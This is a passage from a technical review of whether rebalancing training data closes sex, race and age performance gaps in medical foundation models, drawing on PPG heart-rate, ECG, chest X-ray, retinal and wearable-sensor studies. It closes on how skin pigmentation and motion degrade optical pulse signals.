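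In some of the 24 cases, the model estimated heart rate so poorly that a change of a few tenths in the gap means nothing. GPT-PPG trained on MIMIC was wrong by about 48 beats per minute on DaLiA, and MOMENT trained on MIMIC was wrong by about 60 on BUT-PPG, where always guessing 76 would give a far smaller error. The published table also omits confidence intervals, so many of the smaller differences between mixes may be noise. The experiment does show that no mix removed the gap on DaLiA, including the one in which women outnumbered men four to one.

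### Frozen models with balanced reference data

Fine-tuning changes the whole model, so a gap that appears afterwards could come from pretraining or fine-tuning. Kataria and colleagues therefore also tested the frozen models with a nearest-neighbour probe. For each test window, the probe finds the labelled windows with the most similar model representations and estimates the heart rate from theirs. The labelled windows were balanced by sex. The table gives the MAE, with the signed gap (women minus men) in brackets. Each column heading gives the source of the labelled windows, then that of the test windows.

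| Model | MIMIC → MIMIC | MIMIC → BUT-PPG | MIMIC → DaLiA | BUT-PPG → BUT-PPG | BUT-PPG → MIMIC | BUT-PPG → DaLiA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOMENT | 3.76 (−0.89) | 7.39 (+1.29) | 10.56 (+0.91) | 10.37 (−0.68) | 19.83 (−1.25) | 23.09 (+2.39) |
| Chronos-2 | 7.81 (+0.56) | 7.25 (−0.42) | 13.38 (+3.66) | 12.73 (+0.10) | 18.72 (−0.81) | 19.69 (+2.42) |
| GPT-PPG | 14.12 (+0.33) | 4.05 (−1.44) | 13.62 (+4.28) | 10.23 (−0.58) | 17.05 (−0.86) | 18.18 (+3.06) |
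| MOMENT-PPG | 4.90 (−0.54) | 9.31 (+0.23) | 11.55 (+1.53) | 7.32 (−2.44) | 15.47 (−0.22) | 17.83 (+2.82) |

All eight gaps on DaLiA again disadvantaged women. MOMENT and Chronos-2 were pretrained without PPG, so a shortage of women's pulse recordings at that stage can't explain their gaps. The labelled windows were balanced too. The remaining explanations lie in what the DaLiA windows from women and men contain, and in how well the labelled windows from another dataset match them.

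Lower error did not mean a smaller demographic gap either. When the labelled and test windows both came from BUT-PPG, MOMENT-PPG had the lowest error of the four models and the largest gap. When the labelled windows came from MIMIC and the test windows from BUT-PPG, GPT-PPG had both the lowest error and the largest gap.

### Inverse-frequency weights

Panchumarthi and colleagues kept each dataset as it was, rather than constructing several mixes, and compared ordinary fine-tuning with fine-tuning under inverse-frequency weights, which give women and men equal influence. They fine-tuned all layers of the 19-million-parameter GPT-PPG on each of three datasets, then tested each model on the dataset used to fine-tune it and on the other two. They report absolute gaps.

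| Trained on → tested on | Gap, unweighted | Gap, weighted | MAE, unweighted | MAE, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DaLiA → BUT-PPG | 2.36 | 1.30 | 19.23 | 13.44 |
| DaLiA → MIMIC | 0.80 | 1.06 | 24.74 | 22.72 |
| BUT-PPG → DaLiA | 6.99 | 6.86 | 17.62 | 17.65 |
| BUT-PPG → MIMIC | 0.85 | 0.86 | 24.74 | 24.62 |
| MIMIC → BUT-PPG | 4.93 | 3.76 | 18.68 | 29.64 |
| MIMIC → DaLiA | 6.75 | 7.59 | 34.95 | 25.24 |
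| DaLiA → DaLiA | 0.49 | 0.30 | 4.28 | 4.28 |
| BUT-PPG → BUT-PPG | 3.15 | 3.13 | 9.94 | 9.94 |
| MIMIC → MIMIC | 2.62 | 2.68 | 9.76 | 9.76 |

With weighting, the gap fell in three of the six transfer directions between datasets and rose in the other three. The average gap fell from 3.78 to 3.57 beats per minute, but the confidence intervals for the weighted and unweighted gaps overlap in all six directions. The other two mitigation methods, GroupDRO and adversarial training, each narrowed the gap in only two directions. These results, from the paper's own table, contradict its statement that the three methods "consistently reduced fairness gaps compared to unbalanced fine-tuning across all dataset transfers".

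The gaps also did not change in the direction expected from the weighting. Women supply most of the MIMIC windows, so weighting increases men's influence and should help men relative to women. The opposite happened when the researchers tested the MIMIC-trained model on two other datasets. The gap grew on DaLiA, where men had the larger error, and shrank on BUT-PPG, where women had the larger error. Within MIMIC, men had an error of 11.40 and women 8.77 before weighting, and men's error was still 11.43 afterwards.

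A developer who chose between these models by the smaller gap alone would have picked the one with larger errors for both women and men in both comparisons. From MIMIC to BUT-PPG, weighting narrowed the gap by 1.17 beats per minute, but men's error rose from 16.17 to 27.72 and women's from 21.10 to 31.48. From MIMIC to DaLiA, weighting widened the gap, but both sexes' errors fell by more than 9 beats per minute.

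Weighting worked most clearly within DaLiA, where it reduced the gap from 0.49 to 0.30 beats per minute with no loss of accuracy. Changing the model size had larger effects, even without weighting. In transfer from MIMIC to BUT-PPG, replacing the 19-million-parameter model with a one-billion-parameter model cut the gap from 4.93 to 2.65. In transfer from MIMIC to DaLiA, a 345-million-parameter model raised the gap from 6.75 to 8.85.

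Panchumarthi and colleagues also measured how differently the models' last layers represent women and men. Weighting reduced that difference by 13%, more than either other method did. A model can evidently represent women and men more similarly without becoming equally accurate for them.

### A disagreement about DaLiA

The two sets of experiments gave opposite results on DaLiA. Panchumarthi and colleagues found larger errors for men with every method and training set, while Kataria and colleagues found larger errors for women with every model and training mix. This is all the more surprising because Panchumarthi and a co-author, Hyunjung Gloria Kwak, ran the fairness experiments for both papers.

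Both papers report results for GPT-PPG fine-tuned on BUT-PPG and tested on DaLiA. In the earlier paper, the model's error without weighting was 14.42 for women and 21.41 for men. In the later one, the balanced version had an overall error of 27.34 and a gap of 14.30, which implies errors of about 34 for women and 20 for men if half the test windows came from women. The errors for men are similar in the two papers, so almost all of the discrepancy is in the errors for women.

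The participants are the same as in *Deep PPG*, for which Reiss, Indlekofer and colleagues (2019) recorded eight women and seven men, all staff or students at their research centre, as they cycled, drove, ate lunch and worked. Women supply 54.3% of the windows in the paper discussed above, close to their 53.3% share of the participants, so its sex labels appear to match the original ones. The labels in a test set balanced by design can't be checked this way.

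A difference in window length is probably not the explanation, because both studies seem to have started from the same overlapping eight-second windows. Panchumarthi and colleagues report cutting the signals into one-second windows without overlap, while Kataria and colleagues used eight-second windows. But the dataset holds about 36 hours of recordings, which would make about 130,000 one-second windows, and Panchumarthi and colleagues list only 64,697. Starting an eight-second window every two seconds, as Reiss and colleagues did, produces that number. The 143.8 hours of DaLiA data listed in the later paper correspond to the same number of eight-second windows.

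The choice of test data is a more plausible explanation. To make the test set half female, Kataria and colleagues had to leave out either about 5,500 windows from women or all the data from at least one person. Dropping windows at random would barely change the average error, but dropping a person could change it a lot. Reiss and colleagues describe one participant as a clear outlier, with a much higher average heart rate than anyone else. If a model's error on one of seven people is 35 beats per minute higher than on the others, that person raises the group's average error by 5 beats per minute.

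The spread of heart rates may also contribute. In the full dataset, a quarter of men's readings exceed 110 beats per minute, while a quarter of women's exceed 97. A model that transfers badly and predicts values near the middle of the range will make larger errors for men. That would explain the earlier result but not the later one, in which GPT-PPG transferred even worse and women had the larger errors. The papers also scaled the signals differently and used versions of GPT-PPG pretrained on different amounts of data. The direction of the gap on DaLiA will remain uncertain until someone reports errors for each of the 15 people, but neither study found a mix or a set of weights that closed the gap in transfer from another dataset.

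### An ECG model trained on one sex

Skewed training data do not always produce a gap. Hsieh, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence electrocardiography for left ventricular systolic dysfunction demonstrates preserved performance*, went further than a 20:80 mix and trained a model on men only, on women only, and on both. The model had to detect left ventricular systolic dysfunction, a weak heartbeat in which the main pumping chamber ejects less than 40% of its blood each time it contracts. Doctors diagnose the condition with an ultrasound scan, but the model used a ten-second, 12-lead ECG.

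The researchers pretrained the model on 983,200 ECGs by masked reconstruction, hiding 75% of each. For fine-tuning and testing, they had 44,815 patients with an ECG and a scan taken no more than 30 days apart. The training sets were equal in size, and the test set of 4,663 men and 4,300 women stayed the same.

| Training data | AUROC, women | AUROC, men |
|---|---|---|
| Men only | 0.882 | 0.891 |
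| Women only | 0.864 | 0.858 |
| 52% men, 48% women | 0.875 | 0.880 |

The model fine-tuned only on men's ECGs ranked women's risk better than the model fine-tuned only on women's. A likely reason is that the men's training set included more people with the condition, which seems to be more common among men in these data. As in BUT-PPG, the content of the examples may have mattered more than which group they came from.

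The results by race are similar. Hsieh and colleagues trained the model on White patients only, on everyone else, and on a nearly even mix of the two. For Black patients, the AUROC was 0.925 with White-only training, 0.908 with training on everyone else, and 0.916 with the mix. For White patients, it was 0.907, 0.907 and 0.910. The mix was clearly best only for Asian patients, at 0.925 against 0.907 for White-only training and 0.900 for training without White patients. On data from a New York hospital, the AUROC ranged from 0.822 to 0.917 across groups and training sets.

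This is strong evidence that a large pretrained model can learn to detect a condition from one group's data and then detect it in another group. It is also consistent with the heart-rate experiments, where large changes in the fine-tuning mix likewise had little effect on the gap. With mixed training, the gap was 0.005 in AUROC between the sexes here and several beats per minute on DaLiA. Balancing removed neither, and it should not be expected to remove a gap that imbalance did not cause.

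But AUROC is limited evidence that a model serves everyone equally. If a model gave women uniformly lower scores, their AUROC would not change, but the model would miss more of their cases at a shared threshold. Hsieh and colleagues report sensitivity and specificity by race but not by sex. The differences by race are modest: with mixed training, sensitivity was 0.846 for White, 0.858 for Asian and 0.882 for Black patients.

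They do report one other measure by sex, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged people who have the condition, and the area summarises it over all thresholds. With mixed training, the area was 0.433 for women and 0.596 for men. Much of this difference probably reflects how common the condition is in each sex. Suppose a model flags 80% of people with a condition and 20% of people without it, in both sexes. If 14% of men and 7% of women have the condition, 39% of flagged men have it, but only 23% of flagged women do. The model distinguishes people with the condition from those without it equally well in both sexes, but a flagged woman is more likely than a flagged man to have an unnecessary scan.

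Hsieh and colleagues suggest that regulators might reconsider strict demands for demographic balance. They also warn that calibration and error rates could still differ between groups, and that their result should not be extended to other tasks without testing. All their patients had been sent for a heart scan, so the model's performance in healthy people with no symptoms is unknown.

### Changing the pretraining data

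None of these signal experiments changed the demographic mix of the pretraining data. Hsieh and colleagues fine-tuned on one sex, but their model had already been pretrained on nearly a million ECGs from several collections. If a model gains most of its ability in pretraining, the mix at that stage may be the one that matters. The evidence on this comes from medical imaging models, which are also pretrained and then fine-tuned, though their data have no motion artefacts or sensor contact problems.

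In *How Fair are Medical Imaging Foundation Models?*, Khan, Afzal and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning. They fine-tuned six foundation models, three pretrained on everyday photographs and three on X-rays, to detect diseases in chest X-rays. The fine-tuning data were 78% White, 15% Asian and 7% Black. For a second round of fine-tuning, they cut every racial group to the size of the smallest.

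Balanced fine-tuning improved racial equality relative to a model with no pretraining, but the six models still differed. In most cases, those pretrained on X-rays had larger gaps than those pretrained on photographs. All six had the same fine-tuning data, so pretraining must account for this difference. But wrong labels or harder cases in one group would leave a gap in all six models, so the comparison does not support Khan and colleagues' conclusion that the remaining gap is mainly due to pretraining. Balancing also shrank the training set, so the gaps before and after are not directly comparable.

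Pretraining on more data narrowed the gaps slightly. The race gap in AUROC was 3.09 percentage points with one X-ray collection, 2.85 with a larger one and 2.82 with both together, and the sex gap was 1.58, 1.49 and 1.29. But using all of the larger collection instead of 30% of it reduced the race gap only from 2.86 to 2.85, so adding X-rays from another hospital may have helped more than adding X-rays from the same one.

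Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding pre-training data effects in retinal foundation models*, ran a much better controlled comparison. They pretrained models in the same way on two sets of 904,170 retinal photographs each, one from an eye hospital in London and the other from a diabetes prevention programme in Shanghai. The average age was 69 in London and 47 in Shanghai. People under 40 contributed 1.5% of the London data and 27.9% of the Shanghai data, while people over 70 contributed 3.6% of the Shanghai data. The sets also differed in sex (52.8% female in London, 36.8% in Shanghai) and ethnicity, since everyone in the Shanghai set was Chinese.

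The researchers then adapted both models to detect diabetic eye disease in London patients. Performance differed by age as expected from the data. With a frozen model and a linear probe, the Shanghai model's AUROC for diabetic retinopathy was 0.073 higher than the London model's in patients under 40 and 0.047 lower in those over 70. There was no such pattern for sex or ethnicity. In one test of detecting retinal swelling, the Shanghai model, which was pretrained only on Chinese people, outperformed the London model by 0.111 among White patients.

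Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that the shape of the retina's blood vessels changes visibly with age, and the models' internal representations of the images also grouped by age. Differences by sex and ethnicity were much fainter. A model trained on very few images of young people's eyes therefore lacks information it needs, whereas having few images of women's eyes may make little difference.

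The two cohorts also differ in their cameras and in how many people were ill, so age may not be the whole cause. To test the effect of age more directly, the researchers replaced a third of the London images with 300,000 synthetic images of younger eyes. The new model detected diabetic retinopathy significantly better in young patients, both with a linear probe and after fine-tuning, and its overall performance was mostly unchanged. This is the best evidence in this group of studies that rebalancing can work, in this case for a trait that changes the image (age) and a group that had been almost absent from the training data. However, the synthetic images imitated the Shanghai cohort, so they may also have added features of that cohort unrelated to age.

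The retinal result makes age a more promising target than sex for pulse signals, because PPG reflects arterial elasticity and arteries stiffen with age. Nobody has yet shown this with a matched pair of pretrained signal models.

### When an equal mix is not the fairest one

*(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection* (Meissen, Breuer and colleagues, 2024) varied each group's share of the training data in much finer steps, from 0% to 100%, in three X-ray collections. The number of images stayed constant, and every version was trained ten times. The models learned only from X-rays of healthy chests and then scored how abnormal each new image looked. This resembles pretraining, since the model learns what is typical of the data without learning any diagnosis.

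Hsieh and colleagues base their finding mainly on a modified AUROC that changes when one group's scores shift. It calculates sensitivity at each threshold from all patients together, but the false-positive rate from one group only. If the model scores healthy women as abnormal, the result for women falls. The ordinary AUROC within each group did not reveal the effect of changing the mix of patients in the training data. In one dataset, adding men or older patients left every group's ordinary AUROC about the same or lower.

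With the new measure, each group's result rose in a nearly straight line with its share of the training data, so under-representation did cause harm. But even with balanced training data, the models did significantly better for men than for women in all three collections, for example 0.71 against 0.60 in ChestX-ray14. They also did significantly better for one age group than for the other in each collection, though not always for the same one. The main model showed no significant gap between Black and White patients.

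Going from no women to only women raised women's result by about 0.09 and lowered men's by about 0.05. Because the lines are straight, going from half women to only women would narrow the gap by half that total, or about 0.07, which is less than the 0.11 gap in ChestX-ray14. The most equal results in that collection came from a training set with no men. In the other two collections, they came from sets that were 70% and 80% female.

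Meissen and colleagues conclude that some groups are harder for such models to learn than others. They mention wrong labels as another possible cause, since software had extracted the diagnoses from radiologists' reports. To get equal results, a developer would have to choose the training mix by measuring the performance gap, and part of the reduction in that gap would come from making the model worse for men.

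## The view that some groups still have too little data

Meissen and colleagues found performance gaps in X-ray models even when every group had the same share of the training data, and concluded that some groups are harder to learn. But an equal share can still be too little data, because a model learns from the number and variety of people in a dataset, and rebalancing sets only the proportions. A group can supply half the signal windows and still have too few people and too little variety among them.

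### How equal shares can fall short

DaLiA has nearly equal numbers of women and men, but its eight women all came from one research centre and can't be expected to represent the full range of women's pulses. Eight more women from that centre would add less variety than eight women of other ages and states of health.

The heart-rate experiments also balanced windows instead of people, so their equal counts can hide a shortage of different women.

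Some methods of balancing make the shortage worse. Khan and colleagues cut all three racial groups to the size of the smallest, which left only about 21% of the X-rays. The amount of data from Black patients stayed the same, but the model lost most of what it could have learned about chests in general from the other patients.

Weighting keeps all the existing data but adds no new people. In *Representation Matters*, Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) proved that when a group needs an unusually large weight, a dataset with more examples from that group would give the same training objective on average, with less random error. In their experiments on images, book reviews, online courses and census records, weighting helped most when a group was almost absent. It made little difference on two of the five datasets and increased the error on a third.

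### The allocation law

Rolf and colleagues also proposed a formula for how a group's error depends on the make-up of the training data:

error of group g ≈ a_g / n_g^p + b_g / N^q + δ_g,

where n_g is the number of training examples from the group and N is the total number from all groups. The first term shrinks as the group's own sample grows. The second shrinks as the whole dataset grows, whoever supplies the data. The last, δ_g, is the error floor, which remains however much more data of the same kind the developer adds. Researchers estimate the constants by training models on many subsets of different sizes and mixes.

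The amount of data from a group can matter separately from the total amount. Suppose a measurement rises with blood pressure at the same rate in two groups but starts from a different level in each. Data from both groups help to estimate the rate, but only a group's own data help to estimate its starting level.

In this invented example, a model estimates heart rate for two groups. The own-group term is 20/√n beats per minute for both, and the floor is 2 for the larger group and 4 for the smaller one. The table omits the shared term because it is the same for both groups and cancels out of the gap.

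| People in training | Split | Error, larger group | Error, smaller group | Gap before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80:20 | 4.24 | 8.47 | 4.24 |
| 100 | 50:50 | 4.83 | 6.83 | 2.00 |
| 10,000 | 80:20 | 2.22 | 4.45 | 2.22 |
| 10,000 | 50:50 | 2.28 | 4.28 | 2.00 |

Balancing cuts the gap by more than half with 100 people but hardly changes it with 10,000, because the smaller group's 2,000 people are already enough to make its own-group term small. In both cases, balancing removes the part of the gap caused by unequal sample sizes and leaves the difference of 2 between the floors.

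A developer could equalize the two errors by training on even fewer people from the group with the lower floor. With 100 people, a 22:78 split gives both groups an error of about 6.26. With 10,000 people, the developer would have to keep only 83 from the lower-floor group. That group's error would rise from 2.28 to 4.20, while the other group's would fall by just 0.08.

In this example a shortage of data explains none of the gap that remains at 50:50, because both groups have the same own-group term. A shortage could explain the gap only if that term differed between the groups. It will differ if one group's windows come from fewer people, or if its members vary more, so that the model needs data from more of them to learn the general pattern. Suppose instead that both floors are 2, but the smaller group's own-group term is 40/√n. The gap is then 2.83 beats per minute with 50 people from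 each group and 0.28 with 5,000 from each.

A study with 50 people per group would therefore find similar residual gaps in the two cases, 2.00 and 2.83. With ten thousand people, the gap would nearly disappear in one case and stay the same in the other.

The law also gives the mix of training data with the lowest average error over the whole population. Under the constants in the table, if the smaller group makes up 20% of the population, it should supply about 28% of the training data, regardless of the floors. A developer who wants the lowest average error would therefore collect less data from the smaller group than one who wants equal representation, which requires 50%.

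The shared term is the weakest part of the law, because it assumes that more data from any group improves performance for every group. Rolf and colleagues found an exception in a collection of skin images. One source study supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, and all 7,401 were benign. Leaving that study out raised the AUROC on images from the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905.

### Bias, variance and noise

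The allocation law describes how error falls with sample size but not what the error consists of. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's error into three parts. The split uses the average prediction each person would get if the same kind of model were trained on many random samples of the same size.

- Variance is how far the individual models scatter around that average.
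- Bias is how far the average lies from the best prediction that anyone could make from the available inputs.
- Noise is the error that even this best prediction would make.

For squared error, the three parts simply add up:

error of group g = noise_g + bias_g + variance_g.

The gap between two groups is then the sum of the differences in noise, bias and variance. A similar formula holds for error rates in classification, except that variance sometimes produces the right answer by chance when the average model is wrong about someone. The proof does not cover the MAE, so the decomposition is only a guide for most heart-rate studies.

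Training on more people from the group reduces variance. A more flexible model reduces bias, for example when a single straight line cannot fit both groups. Noise falls only when the developer measures something new that is relevant to the outcome, such as movement alongside the pulse. Noise here includes all relevant information missing from the inputs, as well as electrical or optical interference.

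Reweighting mainly affects bias. If a model is too simple to fit both groups, giving the smaller group more weight makes the model fit that group better. But it also makes the result depend more on a few people, which can increase variance. Chen, Johansson and Sontag proved that if the groups differ in noise, no model can have equal errors unless it has more information or is deliberately made worse than the best possible model for at least one group.

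In the allocation law, variance is part of the error that shrinks as data is added. The floor contains the noise and any bias that would remain with unlimited data. A better model may reduce that bias and lower the floor, so a high floor is not always due to the group or its signals.

### Estimating a group's floor

A learning curve plots a model's error against the amount of training data. To draw one for a single group, researchers set aside test participants, train on progressively larger random samples of the remaining people, and measure the group's error each time. They repeat this with different samples, average the results and fit a curve of the form

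error of group g ≈ a_g / n_g^p + δ_g.

The level at which the fitted curve flattens out is the estimate of the floor.

In the invented example, the smaller group's error would be 8 beats per minute with 25 of its members, 6 with 100 and 5 with 400. Each fourfold increase in people reduces the error by half as much as the previous one. If that continues, further reductions of 0.5, 0.25 and so on would add up to 1, so the error would level off at a floor of 4 beats per minute.

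The floor has to be extrapolated beyond the data, so small inaccuracies in the measured errors have large effects on the estimate. If the third error had been 4.8 instead of 5, the same calculation would put the floor at 3. Chen, Johansson and Sontag warn that the floor is hard to estimate at practical sample sizes because the shrinking term usually dominates.

Rolf and colleagues had this problem with book reviews. Their fit gave history books a floor of 0.41 and fantasy books a floor of practically zero, though the fantasy estimate had a standard deviation of 0.72. The own-group exponent for fantasy was 0.020, so ten times as much data would reduce the own-group term by only about 4.5%. A term that shrinks this slowly is effectively a floor for any dataset a developer could collect.

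They also tested whether a small pilot study could guide later data collection. Using 2,500 reviews from each genre, they estimated which mix of genres in a new dataset of 40,000 reviews would minimise the higher of the two genres' errors. Across ten random pilots, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82%.

Learning curves for signal data should plot error against the number of people rather than the number of signal windows. Error can level off as a model learns from more windows of the same 20 people, then fall again when a twenty-first person is added. If every group grows at once, the curve also reflects the data added from other groups. To measure one group's contribution, researchers have to add people from that group while holding the others constant.

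Chen, Johansson and Sontag drew such curves for three tasks, none of which used physiological signals. The results supported the shortage view for some tasks but not for others. The squared error was 0.224 for reviews of books by men and 0.358 for reviews of books by women, and the curves suggested that more reviews of women's books could remove the gap completely. When the task was to predict from census records whether someone earns over $50,000, the gap in the share of high earners missed shrank by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. They estimated that with unlimited data this gap would still be about 4 percentage points, and the gap in false positives about 8.

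The medical task was to predict deaths from the clinical notes of 25,879 intensive-care patients. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, although they made up only 3.4% of the data and White patients made up 70.8%. Hispanic and Black patients had very different error rates, although about 10% to 11% of each group died. Some gaps between groups narrowed as the training set grew, and the error in each group appeared to approach a limit. A shortage of examples was not the main reason some of these groups had higher errors than others.

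### Chest X-rays and the case for balance

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) provided the best-known evidence that representation matters in medicine. They trained networks to detect 14 chest diseases using X-rays from a collection of 112,120, and varied the share of women in the training data from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 percentage points. Each training set had 48,568 images, with equal numbers of cases of each disease for men and women. They repeated the experiment 20 times.

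Larrazabal and colleagues found that models trained on X-rays from one sex did worse on the other. Even when the under-represented sex made up 25% of the training data, its average AUROC was significantly lower than with balanced data. They found the same pattern with two other network designs and in a second X-ray collection, and called on regulators to include gender balance in their recommendations.

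For either sex, a model trained half on men and half on women did about as well as a model trained on that sex alone. This result supports balanced training, but it also limits what more data could achieve. Going from half to all of the images doubles a group's sample, which should have visibly improved performance if a shortage of that group's data had still been causing much error. Any gap left at 50:50 in those data was therefore unlikely to close with more images of the same kind.

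Later work confirmed that such gaps exist. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) re-examined both collections in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias for Chest X-ray*. Some patients had one X-ray and others had up to 184, so a few people could dominate training. Weng and colleagues used one image per patient, so that a set balanced by images was also balanced by people, and trained on sets with 0%, 50% and 100% women.

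The share of women in the training data affected the results, strongly for some diseases. But in one collection, models detected a collapsed lung better in men than in women even when trained only on women. In the other collection, the pattern for this diagnosis was reversed. Weng and colleagues then trained models on balanced data from one collection and tested them on the other. A large gap appeared only when the test images came from the first collection, regardless of where the training images came from. The gap therefore depended on the test images, which a shortage of women in the training data can hardly explain.

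### Who is missing from wearable data

X-ray collections at least include people who go to hospital, but contributing to a wearable dataset usually requires owning a suitable device, knowing how to use it and agreeing to share the data. In *Uncovering Bias in Personal Informatics*, Yfantidou, Sermpezis and colleagues (2023) describe this as a barrier that photo and voice collections do not have. They studied MyHeart Counts, a US heart study in which 50,000 people used a phone app. Only 4,920 shared basic activity data such as steps, so nine in ten people who had already joined the study are missing from its activity data.

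Yfantidou and colleagues trained models to predict a person's steps for the next day from the previous 48 hours. The models passed on biases in the data and sometimes amplified them, and personalised versions amplified them considerably. Bias most affected women and people with diabetes, joint problems or high blood pressure, and people with chronic illness are among those it is most important for a health model to serve.

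The study is weaker evidence about accuracy. It counts predicting lower activity for one group as bias, but that prediction may be correct if the group walks less. It also combined all non-white participants into one category, so it cannot show which ethnic groups lack data. The groups with too few people sharing step counts may also not be the groups with too few usable pulse recordings.

More recent studies have required more of participants than owning a watch. For one of the labelled studies behind SensorFM, Narayanswamy and colleagues required participants to have three months of earlier Fitbit data, with use on at least 75% of days. Of the 4,416 people who enrolled, 1,655 had complete data, including a fasting blood test. The sleep study required a current Fitbit and a suitable Android phone. The mental health study set out to recruit more people from under-represented groups, but excluded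 anyone whose health severely restricted their movement. People who are ill, work irregular hours or own an older phone may find these requirements harder to meet.

Ownership also varies by brand. Women outnumber men in SensorFM's pretraining data, which Narayanswamy and colleagues attribute to women adopting Fitbits more often. In MyHeart Counts, most participants are men. These figures cover only people who took part, so they don't show what share of each group owns a device. In a *PLOS Medicine* editorial, *From wrist to research*, Kaur (2026) argues that smartwatch data cannot support equitable heart research until researchers overcome ethical and logistical barriers.

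People aged 80 or over make up 2.1% of SensorFM's pretraining data, but that is still 104,315 people. The labelled studies include 19 people in this age group. The shortage is in labelled data, which balancing the pretraining data by age would not increase.

Some groups may also have too few cases of rare diagnoses. SensorFM's cardiovascular task has 1,524 people, of whom 2.3%, or about 35, reported a diagnosis. Black participants make up 4% of the labelled studies overall. If they made up the same share of the people with a diagnosis, there would be only one or two of them.

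### Whether larger models help every group

If a shortage of data causes the gaps, training on far more people should narrow them. Narayanswamy and colleagues trained SensorFM in four model sizes on samples of 5,000, 50,000, 500,000 and five million people. When trained on five million people, the largest model had a 31% lower loss than the smallest when filling in hidden data, and its AUROC on the health classification tasks was 0.09 higher on average. Performance was still improving when they increased the data and the model size together.

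The main text gives these gains for all participants together. A 31% fall in average loss could mean that loss fell 31% for everyone. If all groups started with the same loss, it could also mean that loss fell 35% for four-fifths of people and 15% for the rest. The model would then have improved for both groups while the gap between them grew.

Narayanswamy and colleagues already have models trained on four sample sizes, and their labelled studies record age, sex and ethnicity. They could therefore plot a learning curve for each group by testing these models separately on women and men, or on white and Black participants, and see whether the errors converge. The estimates would be rough for small groups. Because each larger sample adds people from every group, they would also show the effect of enlarging the whole training population rather than a single group. They could still be informative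 for women and men, with 8,601 and 4,835 labelled participants respectively.

### Groups that gain nothing from a larger share

If the shortage view is right, a model should perform better for a badly served group when that group supplies more of the training data. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, tested this with chest X-rays, skin images, online comments and coloured handwritten digits. For each dataset, they took a model trained on a random part of the data and fine-tuned it on 11 mixes, raising one group's share from 0% to 100% while keeping the total amount of data constant. They averaged the results over nine runs.

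Including a group's own data in fine-tuning helped some groups a great deal and others not at all. The skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its fine-tuning data included no images from that source. The X-ray model was equally accurate for older patients whether it was fine-tuned only on their images or on none of them.

A group's scarcity in the training data did not predict whether performance on that group would improve. Patients with support devices made up less than a fifth of the initial X-ray training data, yet performance on them did not improve when their share of the fine-tuning data rose. Some of the groups with the worst initial performance also barely improved.

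Alloula and colleagues propose that a group's share of the training data matters when the pretrained model represents its members differently from everyone else. They proved part of this, showing that retraining the last layer on a different mix of groups can do little for one group alone if two groups' representations overlap almost completely among people with the same diagnosis. Such an overlap would also keep the groups' sensitivities close together, so the proof cannot explain cases where a group has much lower sensitivity and still gains nothing from a larger share.

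Defenders of the shortage view can reply that the initial model had already seen some members of each group, so a fine-tuning share of 0% did not mean that the group was absent. A fifth of a large X-ray collection may also be enough data for one group. The experiments kept the total amount of data constant, so they show the effect of replacing one group's data with another's, not the effect of enlarging the whole dataset.

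No comparable experiment exists for pulse signals. In the nearest one, Kataria and colleagues found that raising women's share from 20% to 80% removed at most about a seventh of the gap on DaLiA, but they changed the mix of windows, not the number of people. A better test would keep the men's data fixed, add new women in stages, and measure the error for women each time. If that error levelled off well above the error for men while hundreds of new women were still being added, a shortage of women's data could not explain the remaining gap.

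## The view that sensors record some bodies less well

If adding new people to the training data does not reduce a group's error, the recordings themselves may be the reason. A sensor can pick up a weaker or noisier signal from some people than from others, and no model can recover what the sensor missed. This lost information would contribute to the group's error floor.

### How light becomes a pulse signal

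In a PPG sensor, light travels from a light-emitting diode (LED) through the tissue to a detector. Skin, fat, bone and the blood in the veins absorb a roughly constant amount of light. With each heartbeat the arteries swell, and the extra blood absorbs slightly more light. The detector's reading therefore has a large constant part and a pulsing part that is often only about 1% as large.

Watches mostly use green light to measure heart rate. Blood absorbs it strongly, so each beat causes a clear change in the signal. Fingertip oximeters use red and infrared light, which can pass through a finger. Melanin, the pigment in the outer layer of the skin, absorbs green light more than red, and red more than infrared. *Photoplethysmography in Diverse Skin Tones* (Asif, AlSaafeen and colleagues, 2025) gives melanin's absorption of green light as the reason for concern about smartwatches. A watch's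 light crosses the pigment on the way in and again on the way out.

Melanin's light absorption does not change with the heartbeat, so at any single wavelength it dims the constant and pulsing parts of the signal in the same proportion, but the noise from the detector's electronics stays the same. In an invented example where darker skin lets through a quarter as much light as lighter skin, the standard deviation of the pulse is also a quarter as large, while that of the electronic noise is unchanged.

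| | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|
| Constant part | 1,000 | 250 |
| Pulsing part | 10 | 2.5 |
| Pulsing part as a share of the constant part | 1% | 1% |
| Electronic noise | 1 | 1 |
| Pulse relative to noise | 10 | 2.5 |
| Noise after normalising the window | 0.10 | 0.37 |

The last row shows the effect of normalising each window, which developers often do by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Panchumarthi and colleagues standardised their waveforms before fine-tuning. After normalisation, the two windows have the same overall size, so dim light no longer makes a heartbeat look weak. But the division enlarges the noise along with the pulse, and the darker-skinned person's window is still almost four times as noisy. A manufacturer could reduce the difference with a brighter LED, which would use more battery power, or a larger detector, which would take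 up more space.

Many other things weaken the signal. Less blood moves through skin that is cold or has poor circulation, so the pulsing part of the signal shrinks while the constant part barely changes. Fat under the skin can absorb and scatter light without pulsing. A loose strap lets in daylight and lets the sensor slide, while a very tight one squeezes blood out of the skin. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned in 2021 that poor circulation, pigmentation, skin thickness, skin temperature, smoking and nail polish may affect pulse oximeters, and it repeated the list in *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025).

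Movement is a different problem because it can look like a pulse. Someone who takes two steps a second shifts the sensor and the blood beneath it 120 times a minute, so a model may report a heart rate of 120 when the true rate is 95. A brighter LED does not help, since it amplifies the false pulse too.

### Why copying noisy windows does not help

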